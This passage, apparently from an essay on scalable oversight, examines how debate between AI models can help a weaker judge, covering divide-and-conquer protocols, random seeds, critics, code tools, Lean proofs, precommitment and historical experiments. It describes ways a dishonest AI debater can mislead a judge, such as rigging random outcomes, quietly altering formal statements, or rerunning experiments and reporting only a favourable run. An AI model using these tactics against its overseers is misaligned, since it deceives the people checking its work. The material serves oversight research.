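| 672 | Right | 673 to 704 |
| 688 | Right | 689 to 704 |
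| 696 | Right | 697 to 704 |
| 700 | Wrong | 697 to 700 |
| 698 | Right | 699 to 700 |
| 699 | Right | 700 only |

At every stage, the debaters agree on the state just before the disputed steps and disagree on the state just after them. Alice can move the error by lying about a midpoint, but she can't remove it.

Doubling the length of the simulation adds only one exchange, so a million steps need about 20 exchanges. The judge still computes a single step, but also has to read a whole state at each midpoint. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge's work grows in proportion to the size of a state multiplied by the logarithm of the number of steps. One state of a climate model may contain millions of numbers, so the debaters would have to narrow the dispute further, to one number at one moment. Bob also has to be able to run the simulation himself, or he won't know which half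 is false.

### When the process involves chance

Now suppose the 1,024 steps are simulated shots by a player who makes half of them, and Alice presents a run in which every shot goes in. Bob cannot name a false step, because any one shot could go in. The judge checks one shot and finds nothing wrong. But such a run would happen about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts. As Irving and colleagues pointed out in their original proposal, a liar can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is almost impossible.

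Their first answer was to make the random numbers part of the question. The process then has only one possible course, and halving works again. They doubted that trained debaters could learn to predict such a process, especially a chaotic one. This difficulty matters less if both debaters can run the program. The judge could choose the seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers, after both have accepted the program. Each seed produces only one run, which may be atypical, so the judge should use many seeds.

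Irving and colleagues also considered letting Bob point to a statistic that changes implausibly, such as the share of hits in Alice's run, but they didn't expect every case to have a suitable statistic. Bob could instead show a second plausible run with a different ending. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to cast doubt on a typical run. They left the problem open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved this problem for tasks in which small errors do not add up to a different answer. In their protocol, neither debater controls the noise. Alice states the probability of a hit, say 0.5. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the shot is a hit if the result is at most 0.5. If Alice picks 0.83 and Bob picks 0.41, the sum of 1.24 becomes 0.24, so the shot is a hit. As long as one debater picks at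 random, the result is random whatever the other does.

Alice can still lie about the probability. If Bob objects, the judge checks her figure by repeating that one step. This takes about 20 million repetitions, which is far too many for human raters, but a computer can run them quickly if the step is a few lines of code.

The honest debater is guaranteed to win only three-fifths of these debates on average, partly because a single random run may end in the wrong answer. The majority verdict of 101 separate debates would be right about 98% of the time.

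### Whether judges check what a critic tells them

These methods reduce a long dispute to one small check, and they fail if the judge doesn't do it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined whether AI judges carry out such checks. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. They knew which solutions were right, so they could mark the judges' verdicts.

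In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argues alone. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers false.

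Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are right. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

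| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

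The critic helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. It gave them something specific to check, such as an input that makes the proposed program fail.

In the two pairings without a gain, the judge often summarised the critic's disagreement without checking whether the critic was right. The critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred together, five pairings cannot show how much each one mattered. Requiring a judge to test the critic's example before giving a verdict would still be sensible.

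Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message rather than from further rounds of argument. If a calculation can settle a question, the judge may need only one critic to name an error that the judge can check.

### Letting the judge run the code

A judge that works through a program by reasoning can make mistakes that a computer running it would not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical study of people questioning an AI model, distinguishes between a check that passes a false claim even when the person does it properly and a check that the person does wrongly. If the first error happens 5% of the time and the second 2%, a false claim gets through at most about 7% of the time. Running code almost eliminates the second error but does not reduce the first, which comes from the test itself.

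Debate experiments have often kept such tools from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* bars both the debaters and the judge from using tools, including running code. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge, to imitate an AI system that can do more than its supervisor. They used 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much a debater gains by arguing for the true answer. If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to a truthful debater's answer and 0.6 to a liar's, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

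Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method in the study, and consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone. None of the study's five main findings isolates the effect of the calculator. Outside an experiment, there is little reason to deny the judge a calculator.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave an AI judge tools to search the web, run code, and check arithmetic with code, but used no debaters. The judge compares two answers to the same question, decides which tools might help, and reads the results before choosing an answer.

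On long factual answers, the tools raised the share of correct choices from 63% to 81% for a judge with a very simple prompt. With a more detailed prompt, they raised it only from 78% to 80%. Across factual, coding and mathematical tasks, the tools helped in many cases but not all. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), by late 2026 running code and searching had become the main ways for AI judges to gather evidence.

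The code checker in Findeis and colleagues' system can write its own tests, and the judge sees only the checker's final conclusion. If the tests miss the case in which a program fails, the judge will approve a faulty program with more confidence than it would without the checker. A debate partly remedies this, because the opponent has an incentive to find that case. The judge should then run the code itself rather than rely on output that a debater has copied into the argument.

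Even an official set of tests can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another programming benchmark, the debaters' arguments revealed that the tests for some problems did not match the written instructions. A judge who only ran those tests would have enforced a requirement that was not in the instructions.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's community had certified the proof as correct the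 next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own computer checks, which confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after it.

If the proof passes, the judge can ignore its steps, however many there are, and check whether the statement it proves is the one in dispute. For the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that statement should be that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The judge or an expert also has to confirm that the file defines the zeta function correctly and that the proof adds no assumptions.

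Formal statements can differ from ordinary ones in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0 there. A debater could use Lean to disprove the rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, because *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give 3. The disproof would be valid, but for a different kind of subtraction from the one most people mean.

The Lean proof of a theorem about debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues differs from the version in their published paper. In the Lean proof, the random numbers come from an outside source instead of the two debaters, and some constants are different. The paper mentions these differences, but a debater may be less open about such changes, so the opponent should have a chance to challenge the formal statement before anyone runs the checker.

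### Agreeing on the model before it runs

Few questions about the world can be stated completely in Lean. For the rest, a calculation shows only what follows from its assumptions, which may be wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth would have taken between 20 and 400 million years to cool from a molten state, which many geologists thought too short. He had assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, as it does through solid rock. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if the deep interior carried heat outwards more easily, for example by flowing, the Earth could be two or three billion years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Halving Thomson's calculation to look for a false step would have found none, because his error was in the model and not in the arithmetic.

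The coin-flip dispute could go wrong in the same way. A debater who wants the answer to be one half can simulate a million three-flip sequences, pool all the flips that follow heads, and truthfully report that 50% are heads. The opponent can calculate the share of heads among those flips within each sequence, average the shares, and truthfully report 42%. The second program is the relevant one because the 1985 study averaged over players, giving each equal weight. A judge who saw only the first program would reach the wrong verdict even though its calculation was correct.

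The best protection is for both debaters to agree on the model before either sees a result. They should settle what the program will calculate, which rules and inputs it will use, where its random numbers will come from and how many times it will run. They also need to say what each possible result would mean for the question.

A dishonest debater may reject every fair model. The judge can then run each side's version and compare the results. If both results favor the same side, the disagreement about the model doesn't affect the verdict. Miller and Sanjurjo similarly varied the number of hits that counts as a streak. The corrected gap was 5.4 points for streaks of two, 13 for three and 10 for four, so the choice affected the size of the hot hand but not its direction. If the results conflict, the debaters have at least identified the assumption that the verdict depends on. In the dispute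 over the age of the Earth, the judge would then need evidence about how heat moves through the interior.

Reaching agreement step by step may also make the judge's task easier. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a procedure in which two AI debaters, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their differences together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better under the cooperative procedure, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A weak judge might therefore benefit if the debaters cooperate on the model used in the calculation and argue only about what remains. But two debaters that learned from the same texts may share a false assumption, as many physicists shared Thomson's. They would then agree on the wrong model, and the calculation would confirm their mistake.

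## Using a decisive experiment or a single revealed fact

An observation, unlike a calculation, can contradict both debaters when they share a false assumption. The best-known example comes from a prize contest in Paris, where a judge who disbelieved a theory worked out its strangest consequence and a colleague checked whether it occurred.

### The bright spot in the shadow

In March 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for work on diffraction, the spreading of light around the edges of objects. Most leading French physicists followed Newton in treating light as a stream of particles. Augustin Fresnel, a road engineer, thought light was a wave and submitted a memoir in July 1818. Three of the five judges, Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured particles. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had taken no side, and François Arago supported Fresnel.

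Fresnel treated every point of a wave passing an obstacle as the source of a new small wave, and added all the small waves together. Poisson noticed that the sum is easy to work out behind a round disc lit from a point on its axis. The centre of the shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. This is absurd if light consists of particles travelling in straight lines, and Poisson seems to have meant it as a refutation of Fresnel's theory.

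The reason for the spot is that every point on the disc's rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves from the whole rim arrive there in step. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, gives a short derivation for light arriving in parallel rays. Let *A* be the amplitude of the unobstructed light (brightness is the square of amplitude), λ its wavelength, *a* the radius of the disc and *b* the distance to the screen, and let *N* = *a*²/(λ*b*). Through a hole of the same size, the light reaching the centre would have amplitude *A*(1 − e^(iπ*N*)), leaving aside a factor that all the terms share. The disc blocks exactly what the hole lets through, so the amplitude behind the disc is

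*A* − *A*(1 − e^(iπ*N*)) = *A*e^(iπ*N*).

The factor e^(iπ*N*) shifts the wave's timing but has size 1, so the brightness at the centre does not depend on the size of the disc. Behind the hole, the amplitude at the centre is zero whenever *N* is even. Fresnel's equations therefore also implied a dark spot in the middle of a lit circle, which Physics World mentions as a second odd prediction. For red light and a hole 2 mm wide, the spot should appear about 78 cm behind the hole.

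Arago tested for the bright spot with a flame, filters and a 2 mm metal disc that he stuck to a glass plate with wax. He saw the spot, and in March 1819 the judges unanimously gave Fresnel the prize.

Arago later pointed out that two astronomers, Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi, had seen such a spot about a century before, but nobody had understood what it meant. An honest debater who knew the old journals well could have won the point by citing those sightings, without a new experiment.

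### How much the spot persuaded the judges

Silver says the spot gave decisive support to the wave theory. But John Worrall, a philosopher of science who went back to the documents in 1989, found that the judges gave the spot only two sentences in their report, in the second-to-last paragraph.

The judges had plenty of other evidence. Fresnel had measured the positions of the dark bands near the shadow of a straight edge, a slit and a narrow strip, at many distances. In almost every case, the measurements agreed with his calculations to within 1.5%. The only rival entry contained obvious mistakes and ignored earlier work, so in practice the judges could either give the prize to Fresnel or withhold it.

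The spot did not convert the judges who believed in particles either. The Académie des sciences' *350 Years of Science* repeats Worrall's view that Poisson admired Fresnel's mathematics and wanted him in the Academy, but was not convinced that physicists should give up Newton's optics. Poisson reasonably complained that Fresnel could not explain how the small waves arose or why they spread sideways. Biot taught Fresnel's method as a rule for combining rays, without committing himself to waves.

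Historians still disagree about the episode. *State of the field*, a review of why successful predictions matter, contrasts the philosopher Ronald Giere's reading with Worrall's. But the brevity of the report and the judges' later behaviour are hard to reconcile with the popular story. The judges also had an easier job than a debate judge, because they could reward an excellent memoir without deciding what light is.

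A debate can still have an opponent of a theory work out what the theory predicts before anyone checks the result. That happened in the contest, so nobody could accuse Fresnel of adjusting his theory to fit the spot.

### What an experiment tests

Physicists who were not persuaded by the spot had some logical justification. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. To predict a result *R*, a physicist needs the hypothesis *H* and assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ about the apparatus, the surroundings and other laws of nature. If *R* doesn't happen, it follows only that at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false.

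Duhem's main example was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled whether light is made of particles or waves. Newton had explained why light bends on entering water by supposing that the water attracts light particles and speeds them up. In the wave theory, light bends because it slows down. Arago proposed in 1838 to compare the speed of light in air and in water, and Léon Foucault did so in 1850.

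Foucault sent light from a spinning mirror to a fixed mirror a few metres away and back. The spinning mirror turned slightly while the light was travelling, so the returning image shifted to one side, and a longer delay produced a larger shift. Foucault then compared a path through air with a path through a tube of water. Light takes about 10 billionths of a second to cross three metres of air. For three metres of water, the wave theory implied about 13 billionths and Newton's theory about 7.5. The image that came through the water had the larger shift, so light is slower in water, as the wave theory implied.

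Duhem made two objections to calling Foucault's experiment decisive. First, it refuted a whole system, in which light consists of particles and water attracts them in a particular way, so a determined defender could keep the particles and change the forces. Second, even if all particle theories had failed, this would prove the wave theory only if no third possibility existed, and physicists can never be sure of that. Later physics supported the second objection. In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, and physicists now accept these packets, called photons, which don't speed up in water as Newton's particles had to.

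A successful prediction leaves a similar doubt about which assumptions it supports. Leconte, in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, compares two derivations of the bright spot. Poisson started from Fresnel's integrals. Fresnel later gave a simpler derivation, which divides the wave passing the disc into rings of equal area, each half a wavelength out of step with its neighbours. The rings cancel one another except for half of the light from the innermost ring, the same amount that remains when there is no disc. Fresnel's prediction was right, even though he described the brightness in terms of the speed of particles of ether, a medium that physicists later abandoned. Likewise, a debater's correct prediction supports something in the speech, but not every statement in it.

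Duhem's argument is sound, but it does not imply that scientists can blame a failed prediction on whatever they like. Steinle (2024), in *Controlling Induction*, describes how the Scottish physicist David Brewster dealt with one such failure. Light reflected at a certain angle becomes fully polarised, which in modern terms means that its waves all vibrate in one direction. Brewster found that for water, diamond and many other materials, the tangent of this angle equals the refractive index, a measure of how strongly the material bends light. The rule failed for glass. Étienne-Louis Malus, who had measured only glass and water, had concluded that no such rule existed.

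Brewster gave up as well, but he returned to the problem after a year and noticed that different surfaces of the same piece of glass gave different angles. He found that long contact with air had chemically altered some of them. He learned to produce the change and to avoid it, and glass with an unaltered surface obeyed the rule. He could therefore blame the surface without assuming that his rule was true, but reaching that point took him far longer than a debate lasts. Steinle adds that the experiments in the dispute over light usually supported one position without ruling out the others, which is partly why the dispute lasted so long.

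### Putting a number on a faulty set-up

A judge can use the likelihood ratio to give an experiment weight without treating it as decisive. The ratio measures how many times more probable the result is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.95 if Alice is right and 0.05 if Bob is right. The ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Now suppose the set-up fails one time in five, and a failed set-up gives either result equally often. The probability of the result is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if Alice is right, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 if Bob is right, so the ratio falls to about 6.

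This matters most when the true answer sounds wrong. If the judge first gives Alice a 5% chance of being right, the odds against her are 19 to 1. A ratio of 19 would raise her chance to 50%, but a ratio of 6 would raise it to only 24%.

| How often the set-up fails | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief in Alice's answer, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19 | 50% |
| 1 time in 20 | 12.8 | 40% |
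| 1 time in 5 | 6.1 | 24% |
| 1 time in 2 | 2.6 | 12% |

Designing a sharper test doesn't help much if the apparatus is unreliable. If one set-up in five is faulty, the ratio would be only 0.9/0.1 = 9 even if a working set-up never gave the wrong result. It is often better to run a control, which is a trial whose correct result everyone already knows. If a working set-up always passes the control and three-quarters of faulty ones fail it, a pass raises the ratio from 6 to about 12.

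These figures assume that a fault favours neither side. If Alice supplies the apparatus and a faulty one always gives the result she wants, the ratio drops to 0.96/0.24 = 4. The judge should therefore get the apparatus from someone with no stake in the answer, or let the opponent inspect it first.

### The experimenter's regress

Experimenters can only run a control if they know what the right result is, and in new areas of research they may not. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should ring very faintly when a wave passes through them. Weber looked for moments when a bar in Maryland and another near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, rang together. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing.

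The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and described a circle in their reasoning, which he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. They judge whether a detector is good by whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Weber could say that his critics had built poor detectors, and they could say that his produced false signals. Collins concluded that experiments alone did not break the circle, and that reputations and one critic's forceful campaign helped end the dispute.

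The critics tried to calibrate the bars by feeding electrical pulses of known size into them. Their way of analysing the data picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. Collins objected that this settles the matter only if real gravitational waves resemble the pulses.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that the critics had good reasons that did not depend on knowing whether the waves existed. His general view is close to the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, which calls physics "a reasonable enterprise based on valid experimental evidence". He pointed to three in particular:

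- Weber reported that his detector and one at the University of Rochester had rung together. The two recordings used clocks set four hours apart, so the events had not been simultaneous.
- A mistake in Weber's computer program had created some of the coincidences.
- Other groups ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found no signal.

Franklin has the better argument here. Collins is right that no rule forced Weber to give in, and he never did. But a four-hour clock error is an error whether or not gravitational waves exist. It is also the kind of small, checkable fault that an opponent in a debate can find and a judge can understand. The gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too faint for Weber's bars to have registered.

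A debate judge can use the same approach when one debater says that an experiment went wrong. The judge should ask for a fault that both sides would recognise as a fault whichever answer is true, such as a wrong clock setting, a mislabelled sample or a failed control. The judge should not accept the argument that the experiment must have gone wrong because its result is impossible.

### Commit first, then reveal

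Few debates can wait for a new experiment, but many turn on a fact that already exists and that the judge hasn't seen, such as a passage in a document or a reading in a laboratory's records. Revealing that fact can do the work of an experiment. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Each debater states an answer and predicts what the hidden fact will turn out to be.
2. Both say what each possible result would mean for the question.
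3. The judge, or someone neutral, reveals the fact.
4. A debater whose prediction failed may still argue that the test was faulty, but has to name a fault that the judge can check.

The first two steps are forms of precommitment, which means stating a claim or predicted result before the evidence appears and not being allowed to change it afterward. Without the third step, the fact that would settle the debate is never revealed.

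The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much precommitment can matter. An honest debater and a lying debater choose the few pixels that the judge sees. In one version, the liar has to name a false digit at the start, and the judge compares only the two digits the debaters named. In the other, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the liar can wait and choose the falsehood that best fits the pixels already shown.

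| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change digit | Honest debater wins, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, making the liar commit to a digit added more than 25 percentage points. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, so poor choices by the liar don't explain the gain.

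Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved last but only 51.0% when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%. A person running a debate without commitment should at least vary who reveals the last piece of evidence.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater therefore could not refute "8" by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink. The same problem could arise in a debate about documents if debaters may quote a file but cannot show that something is missing from it.

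In a related game for people, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate. Alice, who is honest, might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

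The threat of revealing a single pixel is often enough to keep a debater honest about many claims. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel, so the judge can treat his choice not to reveal it as an admission that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game once the players knew how to play, but they had only played it informally.

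Both games rely on pixels that are never wrong and on debaters who can see the whole image. With a real measurement, the judge has to allow for a faulty set-up. If neither debater knows the result, the threat of revealing it is also much weaker.

### When a few fact checks make the verdict worse

A small experiment from 2026 found that a judge who could check a few facts did worse than one who could not. The experimenter used an AI model to write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, covering their states, wars and trade, and 106 questions about them. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and answering it required several facts from the description and some judgment. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economic position of the state it targeted.

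Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and then argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and had not read the description. After reading the debate, the judge could ask another copy of the larger model to check a limited number of factual claims against the description. That copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

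| Fact checks allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty checks, which comes from only 39. For the larger judge, two checks raised wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller judge's rise with one check, from about 59 to 68, could easily be due to chance. The 0.0% error rate with twenty checks does not show that twenty checks are better than none, because a judge with an error rate of 1.9% would get 39 debates in a row right nearly half the time.

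The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact checker had rejected a true, or nearly true, claim by the honest debater that the judge had asked it to check. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't say whether anyone disputed it. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater's case look false.

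About 80% of the smaller judge's cases went wrong in another way. The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. Suppose the judge confirms that the blockading state kept control of a mountain pass. That fact is equally likely whether the blockade strengthened its target or weakened it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should not change its view.

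The experimenter cautions that the checker's mistakes may reflect the design of this experiment more than a weakness of debate, and that the larger judge was already fairly good at ignoring irrelevant facts. The experimenter also warns that the smaller model may be too weak to judge such debates, and the larger one too weak to argue subtly for a false answer. The top row of the table gives some support for this last worry. A judge who knew nothing about the continents was right 98% of the time from the speeches alone, so the wrong answers may have been easy to spot, and the checks had little room to help.

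Even so, the setting differed from a precommitted test in ways that probably matter. The judge alone chose which facts to check, after the speeches had ended. Neither debater had said what a "yes" or a "no" would mean, and neither could object to the checker's reply. Poisson's spot was a useful fact to check because he had worked out that one theory required it and the other was incompatible with it. If each debater had to name one fact incompatible with the opponent's answer, the judge would waste fewer checks on facts that fit both answers. If the debaters could comment on the replies, the honest one could explain that silence about a dispute isn't evidence that one exists. The 2026 experiment included neither change.

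### Letting a machine run the experiment

If no one has established the decisive fact yet, an AI agent may be able to run an experiment that does. This is easiest for questions about software or AI models, because the whole experiment takes place on a computer. Some chemistry and biology laboratories accept instructions over the internet and carry them out with robots, so a judge could order a test without owning equipment. Growing cells or heating a powder still takes a robot as long as it takes a person.

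Duhem's problem also applies to automated experiments. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 requested new materials in 17 days. The following year, a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis of the X-ray measurements had misidentified many of the products, which were often disordered versions of known compounds. The weak assumption was that this analysis could correctly identify what the robots had made.

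In a debate, an agent working for one side may also repeat an experiment until it gets the result it wants and report only that run. The judge should have a separate agent run the experiment with at least one control, following instructions that both debaters have accepted. Both debaters should get the raw output, because the side the result goes against has the strongest reason to look for faults.

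### Predicting the result instead

Asking a model to predict an experiment's result is a cheaper substitute for running it. In work published in late 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested this in neuroscience by giving language models and human experts pairs of abstracts, one real and one with the main result altered. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%.

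In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked the harder question of which of two ideas for improving an AI system will score higher when tried. A model they trained for the task, which could look up related papers, was right 77% of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time without this training, also did no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, the trained model was right 64% of the time.

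If such a model predicts either outcome equally well, an accuracy of 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. A prediction favoring the surprising answer would then raise a judge's belief in it from 5% to 15%. Better models will be more accurate, but two weaknesses of prediction don't show up in an average score.

A model's prediction of a result is least reliable where the truth is surprising. The model learns from earlier results, so it will tend to predict more of the same. If four-fifths of results are the kind that experts expect, a model could be right about 90% of those and wrong about 75% of the others, and still be 77% accurate overall. A model trained on everything physicists had written about shadows by 1818 would probably have predicted a dark centre, unless it had also done Poisson's calculation.

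A prediction also contains only what was already in the model's training data or instructions. It may still help a judge who knows less than the model. But the debaters have probably learned from the same texts, so the model, unlike Arago's flame and metal disc, is probably not independent of them. When it agrees with one debater, the judge may be getting the same evidence twice.

Predictions are better suited to choosing which experiment to pay for. If the model predicts a result with high confidence and both debaters accept it, the judge can usually skip the experiment. If either debater disputes the prediction, the experiment is worth running.

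## Giving the judge a new instrument

Some disputes depend on a fact that nobody can observe with the equipment at hand. Astronomers had such a dispute when Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis debated the scale of the universe at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 26 April 1920. The debate left the main question open, and observations with a telescope settled it within five years.

### The debate of 1920

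Shapley and Curtis disagreed about the size of the Milky Way and the nature of spiral nebulae, which look like faint whirls of light in the sky. Shapley thought the Milky Way was about 300,000 light-years across and that the spirals were much smaller objects. Curtis thought it was about 30,000 light-years across and that each spiral was a separate galaxy of similar size.

Curtis was right about the spirals. The Milky Way's true width, roughly 100,000 light-years, lies between his figure and Shapley's. Shapley put the Sun about 65,000 light-years from the centre, and Curtis about 10,000. Trimble (1995) notes in *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion* that the modern distance is close to the geometric mean of the two. She lists 14 points on which the men differed and scores the two men nearly equal.

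Some of their arguments depended on things neither could check. In 1885 a new star had flared up in the Andromeda nebula. Shapley argued that if Andromeda were a distant galaxy, the star would have been absurdly bright. Curtis replied that new stars might come in two classes, one much brighter than the other. He was right, though his reply sounded like an excuse, and astronomers now call the brighter class supernovae. Curtis also relied on star counts, which seemed to show a small Milky Way with the Sun near its centre. He didn't know that dust between the stars hides most of the galaxy, because astronomers didn't establish this until 1930.

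The speeches were a poor guide to who was right. Hoskin (1976), in *The 'Great Debate'*, reconstructed the evening from letters and notes. Shapley, who was hoping for a post at Harvard and feared Curtis's skill as a speaker, gave a talk so elementary that he needed six pages to reach the definition of a light-year. Curtis presented a technical argument on typewritten slides and, in Hoskin's view, won. A judge who sided with Curtis because of his performance would have been right about the spirals but wrong about the Sun's position.

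More time would not have helped much. Robert Aitken, an astronomer at Curtis's observatory, had read Curtis's paper and talked at length with Shapley, but was still "on the fence". He thought the value of Shapley's measuring-rod was "not yet sufficiently demonstrated".

### A measurement that favoured the wrong side

The strongest evidence against Curtis was a mistake. Adriaan van Maanen, a colleague of Shapley's at Mount Wilson Observatory in California, had compared photographs of the same spirals from different years and concluded that the spirals were rotating. He reported movements of about 0.02 arcseconds a year in the spiral M101 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

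Even a movement this small rules out a great distance. An object's sideways speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is the angle it moves each year, in radians, multiplied by its distance in light-years. Here the angle is about 10⁻⁷ radians, so at a million light-years the spiral's outer parts would be moving at a tenth of the speed of light. At M101's true distance, about 21 million light-years, they would be moving at twice the speed of light, which is impossible.

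Curtis agreed that such a rotation would refute him if it were real, but he said nobody should trust a shift that small in a fuzzy object over 25 years or less. So the debaters agreed on what the measurement meant, as a good test requires, and disagreed only about whether it was correct, which a listener had no way to tell. Van Maanen was a respected observer, and Curtis had an obvious reason to doubt him.

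A few years later the Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark remeasured van Maanen's photographs on the same machine and found no rotation. According to Trimble, nobody has ever been quite sure what van Maanen did wrong. Shapley later said he had believed the results because van Maanen was his friend. A second measurement by someone else would have been the most useful thing a judge in 1920 could have asked for, and it needed no new equipment.

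### How Cepheids gave a distance

In October 1923 Edwin Hubble, using Mount Wilson's 100-inch telescope, found a Cepheid in the Andromeda nebula. A Cepheid is a star that brightens and fades in a regular cycle. Henrietta Leavitt at Harvard had discovered that Cepheids with longer cycles are brighter. She had studied Cepheids in the Small Magellanic Cloud, which are all at about the same distance from the Earth, so the ones that looked brighter really were brighter. Her discovery made it possible to measure a distance in three steps:

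1. Photograph the star on many nights and time its cycle.
2. Work out its real brightness from the length of the cycle, using Cepheids at known distances.
3. Compare this with how bright it looks. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a star that looks 10,000 times fainter than an identical one is 100 times as far away.

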